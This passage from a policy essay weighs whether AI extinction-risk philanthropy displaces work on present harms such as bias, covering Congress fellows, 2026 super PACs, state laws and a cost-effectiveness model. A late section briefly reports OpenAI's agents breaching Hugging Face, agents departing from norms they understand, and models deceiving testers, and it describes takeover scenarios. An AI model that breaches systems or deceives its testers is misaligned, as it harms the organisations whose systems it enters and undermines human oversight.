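At RAND, it is fairly easy to trace how a donor's interests reached lawmakers. In the month of the first grant, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing plan to several people in the Omidyar Network. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he stressed in the email that it was not a RAND report. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A RAND spokesman said that the licensing document was not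 yet final and that no funder could influence RAND's analysis.

Critics objected to the content of the advice as well as the time it took up. Deborah Raji thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals, and both companies had ties to the donors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that such rules would burden the richest companies most, because only they build the most dangerous systems.

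Levine also said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its policy grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the organization didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 recruitment document that it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", and added that it valued ideological diversity.

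This is good evidence that catastrophic-risk donors had access to lawmakers, but much weaker evidence that present harms got less attention as a result. Politico didn't identify a bill on bias or privacy that an office dropped after a fellow arrived, and some fellows had little to do with AI law. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy technology, election interference and deepfakes between June and November 2023.

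Supporters and critics of the network agreed that it had grown because Congress lacked its own experts. Without Horizon, a senator might have found an adviser who specialized in civil rights or taken one paid by industry. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a group of congressional AI fellows with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

The senators with Horizon fellows also did not produce the laws that critics feared. Blumenthal's licensing plan never passed. In May 2024 Heinrich, Rounds, Young and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy whose most prominent proposal was $32 billion a year for research and development. It did not set out a licensing system or a new law against algorithmic discrimination. Nearly two years later, in a letter that the Economic Policy Institute posted, 40 organizations were still asking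 Congress to protect workers from employers' use of AI.

### Campaign money and lobbying

US charities may not campaign for candidates, so ordinary foundation grants can't legally pay for election ads. The money for those ads comes from companies, individuals and advocacy nonprofits whose donors get no tax deduction. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

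Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

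The table combines figures from the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Citation Needed's tracker *Leading the Future*, Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the Project On Government Oversight.

| Political money in 2026 | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to industry-affiliated political groups from AI companies, executives and investors, before the midterms | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
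| Leading the Future's spending on races | $37.6 million | Citation Needed |
| AI safety groups' and donors' spending on races, to mid-October | $48 million | Curi |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, July to September | $7.5 million | Project On Government Oversight |
| Federal lobbying by Meta, July to September | $5.9 million | Gold |

In elections, the safety side kept up with industry's largest network. By June it was slightly ahead, at nearly $28 million to the network's $22 million (Fortune, 2026).

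But much of the safety money also comes from industry. Citation Needed's *Networks* describes Anthropic as Public First's chief funder, and the $180 million total includes Anthropic's gifts. The company gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the advertising money came from people who also fund alignment research.

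The biggest contest was a June primary for a New York seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on catastrophic AI risks. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Neither network campaigns mainly on biased software or surveillance. Candidates who want support from donors interested in AI may therefore find it more useful to talk about dangerous models than about wrongful arrests, which could narrow the agenda. The safety donors Curi interviewed described a different aim. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, said he had stepped in because he feared that industry money would keep politicians from saying anything about AI. If donors like him make it safer for politicians to support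 regulation in general, bills on present harms could gain votes too.

Lobbying is much less evenly matched. Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). That rate would come to $80 million a year, more than 25 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows. Much of this lobbying concerns social media and other subjects, and the companies disagree about regulation. Still, a bill that limits how they use people's data will meet well-funded opposition whether or not anyone in Washington is worried about extinction. Meta also funds super PACs in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and most rules on present harms have come from the states.

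### Biden's order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both agendas. It required companies that trained the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also directed agencies to address workplace surveillance and discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice. Buolamwini, who warned that month about a loss of "legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive". Officials had drafted it in the months after the extinction statement, when any distraction should have been strongest.

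Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which set back both communities. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for testing advanced models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons. It also called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk. Some work on catastrophic risks could therefore continue as security work, but the administration opposed work on bias. Catastrophic-risk donors are unlikely to have caused that opposition, because it extended well beyond AI and administration officials were soon attacking those donors too.

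The summit at Bletchley Park in England, held days after Biden signed his order, is better evidence for the critics. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments, companies and researchers to discuss the most advanced AI. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered dangerous misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, and loss of control. The other covered AI's effects on society, including democracy, civil rights and fairness. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter.

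The organizers said they didn't mean to minimize bias or job losses, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. This division of work is reasonable, since a designed virus could spread between countries, while a British employer's hiring software mostly affects people in Britain. But it answers the critics only if governments then address the harms left to them. Sunak probably would not have held a summit without the alarm about catastrophe, so the roundtables didn't replace a summit on discrimination, although they took up two days of ministers' time and much of that autumn's political interest in AI.

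The emphasis had shifted by the Paris summit of February 2025, which gave far more room to jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

### The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute

Sunak's government launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, at the Bletchley summit. Politico had reported a few weeks earlier that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate such models. The institute's original plans nevertheless covered harms to society such as bias.

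In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the UK's new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, and gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. These are present harms, even if few AI ethics scholars specialize in them.

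This case looks the most like direct displacement. One public body with a fixed budget stopped working on bias and continued working on catastrophe. People worried about catastrophe had helped to set its priorities, and bias was easy to drop because it had never been central. But ministers made the decision, at a time when they wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with Trump. They also dropped the word "safety". In the United States, Wired reported the following month that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers. These changes removed terms used by both communities, so they are hard to explain as a victory for either.

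### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, mainly addressed present harms. It would have banned a few practices, such as government social scoring, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI in hiring, credit and policing. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Negotiators added those later, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

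Both communities wanted the law to cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for this, and in April 2023 Gebru and the AI Now Institute joined a public call for it, because a biased general-purpose model can spread its flaws to every product built on it. The rules on these models did take up time in late 2023, when negotiators also had to settle police use of face recognition. Rights groups thought the final exceptions for police were too broad, but national governments had wanted those exceptions for their own police forces. France, Germany and Italy had also prolonged the talks on general-purpose models by resisting binding rules.

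The EU AI Act's rules take effect in an order that favors catastrophic-risk work. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk rules, which matter most to people whom software has rejected for a job, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, for two reasons unrelated to extinction risk. Companies had complained about the burden, and the bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind.

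### Laws in the American states

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US law against discrimination by AI. It covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and it required developers and users of that software to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Technology companies objected, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with open misgivings. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Trump singled it out in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, arguing that it could force models to produce false results. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. Business interests and hostility to anti-bias rules are enough to explain these setbacks, without assuming that existential-risk philanthropy contributed.

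California's record in 2025 looks at first like evidence of crowding out. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to fire or discipline workers. A broader bill on automated decisions stalled in the legislature.

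Newsom seems to have preferred narrow bills that companies could tolerate, whichever kind of harm they addressed, so those three results alone don't show that the catastrophe bill took the others' place. Business groups had fought the workplace bill, and Newsom called it too broad. In the same weeks he signed laws on companion chatbots and pornographic deepfakes, and new state regulations against discrimination by hiring software took effect that October. A year earlier he had vetoed the stricter catastrophic-risk bill and signed several bills on deepfakes.

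New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Bores had co-written. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after changes that brought it close to California's law, so catastrophic-risk advocates also had to make concessions to industry. New York City had required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Illinois has also addressed both subjects. Its ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a safety bill for the most advanced models passed there a few months later.

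If catastrophic-risk bills were displacing others across the country, they should make up a sizable share of new laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted roughly 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were the only state laws that year devoted mainly to catastrophes from advanced models. Many of the roughly 100 measures do little about discrimination, since they deal with deepfakes, chatbots or the government's own use of AI. The count also doesn't show how much time legislatures spent on each bill, but two laws can't have displaced very many others.

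### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Since 2025, the main AI dispute in Congress has been over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. Bipartisan opposition defeated two attempts to limit state laws in 2025, according to NOTUS. The first was a ten-year freeze on state regulation. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reports that more than 50 civil rights organizations warned the freeze would end states' efforts against algorithmic discrimination. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

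A June 2026 proposal came closer to trading one kind of protection for the other. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal safety rules for the most advanced models with a three-year override of certain state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

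The draft exempted state laws on how people use AI. But it would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks in AI-made content, according to a Roll Call story that ArcaMax republished. The summaries could help an artist who suspects that a company copied her work, and the watermarks could help a voter trying to identify a fake video. If Congress had passed the draft, people harmed by AI now would have lost some state protections in exchange for a federal law on catastrophes.

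Catastrophic-risk advocates hadn't asked for that exchange. The pressure for an override came mainly from companies that dislike following different rules in each state. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors turned the part on advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has a much narrower override of state law. It would stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit or incident reporting duties on developers where those duties concern catastrophic risks. States could still apply civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws to the use of AI, protect children, and control how their own agencies use it.

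One condition bars state rules on the use of AI from imposing duties on developers over how they build, test or release a model. A law requiring the developer of hiring software to test it for bias appears to fall outside the three forbidden areas, but the company's lawyers could still cite this condition against it.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, supported the narrower version, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favorable, as its title suggests. That group campaigns for AI regulation, including safety rules for advanced models.

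The bill does nothing new for people harmed by biased software. Scott Peters, one of its Democratic sponsors, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing", in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). If he is right, Venkatasubramanian's fear looks justified, because the bill that might pass in time is only about catastrophe. Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, called the bill "only the first step".

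A week before the sponsors introduced the bill, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organizations, asked a House Democratic commission for a quite different policy, with mandatory bias testing, liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect even without intent, and no override of state law at all. The AI Civil Rights Act, which addresses discrimination directly, had not advanced past introduction by August, according to a tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026).

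A catastrophic-risk bill had bipartisan sponsors and months of staff work while a discrimination bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, waited. It is much less clear that the first bill delayed the second. Republicans controlled both houses and the president was attacking Colorado's law, so the AI Civil Rights Act had little chance of passing however the committees spent their time.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had made little progress by the fall either. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Bills against sexual deepfakes have advanced furthest. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims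 sue.

### Joint campaigns

A broad federal override of state AI laws threatens both Colorado's discrimination law and California's catastrophe law, so the two communities have often been on the same side. The second attempt of 2025 would have added a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. When Republicans dropped it, Americans for Responsible Innovation credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The group's president, Brad Carson, is a leading safety campaigner and former congressman who also leads one of Public First's super PACs. He made his case almost entirely with present harms, saying Americans wanted "safeguards that protect kids, workers, and families".

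The June 2026 draft reunited many of the same people. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) hosted a letter in which state lawmakers opposed the override because of AI's harms to children, workers, artists and consumers. Two days later a larger group, including the service workers' union SEIU and the democracy group Common Cause, wrote to the leaders of Congress (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The signers granted that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions", including transparency from the largest developers, but argued that Congress could pass those on their own merits (Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

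These alliances show that people who disagree about extinction can defend the same laws. They are weaker evidence that the two causes generally help each other, because the alliances depend on a common threat. The FRONTIER Act's narrow override removes much of that threat for civil rights groups, which have little reason to care whether a state or the federal government collects reports on catastrophic risks. A safety group that won a strong federal law might also put less effort into defending state privacy rules.

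The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched in 2026 with more than 50 organizations, is an attempt at something more permanent. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, is a co-founder. The institute sits on the steering committee with the Omidyar Network, a member of Humanity AI, as well as Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and the first task it lists is coordinating state, federal and international policy work. A shared plan could keep a bill on bias and a bill on catastrophic risk from competing for the same sponsor in the same month, though the members would still have to agree on which to push first.

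## Whether a shift of resources would be a mistake

Even if extinction warnings have drawn some money or legislative time away from work on present harms, the shift could have done more good than harm. That depends on how large each danger is and how much an extra dollar can do to reduce it.

### How large the risks are

The December 2023 blog post that looked for signs of distraction ended by calling the question unimportant. It argued that people who dismiss existential risk do so because they think it is unreal or unknowable, and hardly ever because it lies in the future. On this view, everybody would make the risk a priority if AI were proven to have more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a few decades. If the chance were clearly minuscule, it would deserve no attention outside science fiction and philosophy.

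Agreement about how likely a catastrophe is would narrow the dispute but probably wouldn't end it. Two donors who both put the chance at 1% could still disagree about whether money can lower it, or whether a small chance of saving everyone justifies neglecting a known injustice.

Critics also doubt that anyone can put a number on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Loi and colleagues point out that we can learn how often a coin lands heads by tossing it repeatedly, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe come from asking experts about something that has never happened. Calculations based on such opinions make guesses look like measurements. Loi and colleagues would rather start from documented harms and from rights, which they think can't simply be outweighed by benefits to other people.

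Even researchers who take AI catastrophe seriously see problems with estimates of its probability. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* calls the AI figures "the most speculative" of those it uses, and notes that AI researchers' answers to one survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. But a donor who ignores a danger because nobody can measure it is in effect setting its probability at zero, and zero is no better supported by evidence than the estimates are.

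The philosopher Seth Lazar has become more sympathetic to work on future risks. In 2023, he and two co-authors argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They thought most people who signed the extinction statement themselves believed runaway AI was some way off and would take a major scientific advance. If so, they argued, existing harms should come first, because people could start reducing them at once. Two years later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar called the complaint that future risks distract from current harms "wrong on every level". He added that future risks might prove morally more serious, and that dismissing the possibility without looking into it was irrational.

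His main example comes from AI ethics. Biased algorithms have so far done less damage than a reader of the early research might have feared, and he credits researchers who exposed the problem before companies and governments had deployed such software everywhere. He does not measure how much harm they prevented, but AI ethics scholars would hardly agree that they should have waited for better statistics.

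### The case from people now alive

Loi and colleagues object most strongly to calculations in which trillions of future people outweigh everyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley agree that democratic governments can't base policy on such calculations, because the calculations would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They base their own case for reducing catastrophic risk on the interests of present people alone. Combining published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put an American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for slightly more than half of the 1%, so the total depends heavily on their least reliable estimate.

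In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much spending a similar risk would justify. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. His baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction and that no amount of spending could remove more than half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk.

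Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates from these assumptions that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on the problem every year for ten years. In 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. The best level is zero in 33.1% of the simulations, where the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

These percentages look much too high by Jones's own figures. He estimates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to measure spending in ten-year units but the value of a life in one-year units. With both in the same units, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the baseline would justify no spending.

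That result covers only American lives and depends on the assumption that the first few billion dollars achieve very little, so it doesn't settle what a donor should do. A donor who can find unusually good projects may do far better.

### What the agents of 2026 changed

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, which made it harder for critics to say that AI escaping human control exists only in thought experiments. In its slides, the MINT Lab, Lazar's research group, rates language models' analysis of moral problems as at least as good as a human expert's, but adds that agents "demonstrably depart from norms they understand". Better understanding therefore doesn't guarantee better behavior, which is one of the main worries in AI safety.

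Fast progress in AI has also weakened the argument that present harms should come first because they are more urgent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that AI could pose extreme risks but prioritized more urgent harms because researchers had limited resources. It also cited evidence that improvement had slowed. AI has advanced rapidly since then, so anyone who wants to postpone work on catastrophic risk has to assume there is less time left to do it.

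None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose someone put the chance at 0.1% before the breach, and thinks such a breach is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. That person should now put the chance at about 0.5%. Someone who thinks such breaches are equally likely in both worlds, because they are ordinary engineering failures that companies learn to fix, has no reason to change the estimate. The breach also doesn't show whether a donor's money would prevent a worse one.

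### An extra $10 million in each field

A donor choosing between the two fields needs to know what one more grant would add. A simple model is:

*good done by a grant* = *expected harm* × *effectiveness* × (*grant* ÷ *field's funding*)

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the harm falls when the field's funding rises by 1%. Dividing by the field's funding accounts for diminishing returns, because the same grant is a smaller percentage increase for a better-funded field.

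Every number in this example is an assumption. Over the next ten years, catastrophic-risk work receives $15 billion and present-harms work receives $1.5 billion, roughly in line with 2026 levels. There is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people in that period, or 80 million expected deaths. Present harms in the same period are as bad as 100,000 deaths. Increasing funding for catastrophic-risk work by 1% reduces the risk by 0.01% of its initial level, while increasing funding for present-harms work by 1% reduces those harms by 0.1%, because people understand present harms better.

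The table shows how much good an extra $10 million would do, in lives saved or the equivalent, when one assumption changes at a time.

| Changed assumption | Grant for catastrophic-risk work | Grant for present-harms work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 533 | 67 |
| Chance of catastrophe is 10% | 5,333 | 67 |
| Chance of catastrophe is 0.1% | 53 | 67 |
| Funding is a tenth as effective against catastrophe | 53 | 67 |
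| Catastrophic-risk work has ten times the funding | 53 | 67 |
| Present harms are ten times as bad | 533 | 667 |

Reasonable people disagree by more than a factor of ten about several of these numbers, so the example can't show which field deserves the money. Nobody has a reliable total for present harms, and the 2023 post criticizes AI ethics scholars for seldom trying to estimate one. Some of these scholars would object to trying, because counting a wrongful arrest as a fraction of a death leaves out much of what is wrong with the arrest.

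The assumption about effectiveness is probably the weakest. The 0.01% comes from a rough calculation by Jones, who applied it to national spending far above anything donors give. If halving the removable risk takes a year of US GDP, as in his full model, the first figure in the table falls from 533 to about nine. Effectiveness could even be negative. If Gebru is right that effective altruist money helped build the AI companies, some of that money made the danger worse.

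Catastrophic-risk giving has more than tripled in a year, and the new AI fortunes could multiply it again, which could quickly change the answer. Returns might fall faster than the model assumes, because the field already lacks people who can judge projects. But a small field can also run short of good projects, and $10 million is a large sum for groups used to grants of $500,000.

The example also shows the difference between displacement and opportunity cost. At a displacement rate of 0.15, a $10 million grant for catastrophic-risk work would take $1.5 million from present-harms work, which would have done about as much good as saving 10 lives under the original assumptions. In every row of the table, the grant does more good than it displaces. Yet in four of the six rows, the donor would have done more good by giving the whole $10 million to present-harms work.

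### The claims of people harmed now

A man jailed because of a false face match has a claim that no such table measures. The company that sold the software and the police department that trusted it owe him redress, and they owe him no less because the same money could help more people elsewhere. He needs a lawyer this week, whatever researchers eventually learn about superintelligence. He also had no say when a few donors, several of them rich from technology, decided that preventing extinction should come first. Telling him that his case matters less because the future is large treats him as a quantity and ignores his rights as a person.

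Loi and colleagues come closest to making this argument in full. They say longtermists treat people as bearers of value to be added up, while a rights-based ethics treats them as ends in themselves. They also want affected communities to help set priorities.

The argument from rights and repair applies most strongly to whoever did the harm. A right not to be jailed on false evidence limits what the police may do, but it doesn't obviously settle which of two good causes a donor should support. A donor who pays for alignment research violates nobody's rights. The duty to repair harm applies most clearly to donors whose wealth came from the systems that caused it.

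A catastrophe would also violate people's rights. It would probably harm the poor most, who have the least access to hospitals, stored food and savings, and who have had no say in the risks AI companies take. Shulman and Thornley's case rests on the lives of people who already exist, so it doesn't require anyone now alive to sacrifice for hypothetical descendants.

Defenders can add that donors achieve the most where governments and markets do the least. According to Gilson (2026), Jones compares the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each keeps racing because slowing down alone wouldn't stop the others. Buyers and investors give the companies little reason to protect the whole world. But the same principle may now favor funding work on present harms. Companies pay for their own safety research, and Britain's AI Security Institute still works on catastrophic risks, while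 the US government has turned against work on bias.

Opinion polls offer limited guidance, because people see present harms as more likely than extinction but about equally severe. Even a clear public ranking wouldn't show donors where another dollar would do the most good, and foundations are useful partly because they can support causes that most voters overlook. Public opinion matters more when donors try to change the law, because laws affect everyone. Shulman and Thornley accept this limit and want longtermists to seek only government policies that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, plus any extra protection for future generations that citizens are willing to pay for.

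### Positions that reject the choice

Some scholars think the two communities have divided the subject badly. In the journal *Science* in 2023, Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, asked on whose terms AI should be made safe. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and called for research that treats an AI system as part of a wider society. Besides testing whether an agent obeys its operator, as a technical team might, a sociotechnical team would ask who the operator is and who could stop them.

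Officials have defined AI safety both broadly and narrowly. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid, with SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. If funders adopted the broad definition, a group that tests hiring software could apply for safety money. But the broad definition wouldn't enlarge the budget, so the group would compete with alignment researchers for the same money.

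In November 2023 Lazar helped organize a meeting to bring together safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We are fighting a shared battle*, argues that the same actors are responsible for both kinds of harm and that broadly the same actions would reduce them. The second claim is plausible for outside audits and limits on companies' power, but less plausible for compensating a wrongly accused man or for research on models that deceive their testers.

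According to a related argument that Swoboda and colleagues assembled from critics' remarks, AI becomes dangerous through human failings such as carelessness and greed, which society should address anyway, so work on extinction risk may need little money of its own. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and that humanity might get only one chance to control a superintelligence.

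Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, connects present harms to extinction more directly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until society collapses irreversibly after a shock it would otherwise have survived.

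Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust official information. Governments busy with their own crises can't cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and each problem makes the others harder to repair.

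One objection is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She acknowledges that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations and find warning signs.

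If she is right, some present-harms grants also reduce existential risk. Suppose, in the earlier example, that accumulated harms also have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and that a 1% rise in present-harms funding lowers this risk by 0.01% of its size. The $10 million grant for present-harms work would then save another 533 lives in expectation, as many as the grant for catastrophic-risk work, because the chance of this collapse and the field's funding are both a tenth as large. Critics who distrust calculations with tiny probabilities would have to distrust this one too.

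The argument also supports work on some present harms more than others. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and her scenario relies on manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and insecure infrastructure. Loi and colleagues suggest a similar path, in which human rights violations weaken democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against larger threats. A donor persuaded by either account might pay to protect elections and power grids before funding one man's lawsuit over a false arrest, unless the suit could change how police everywhere use the software.
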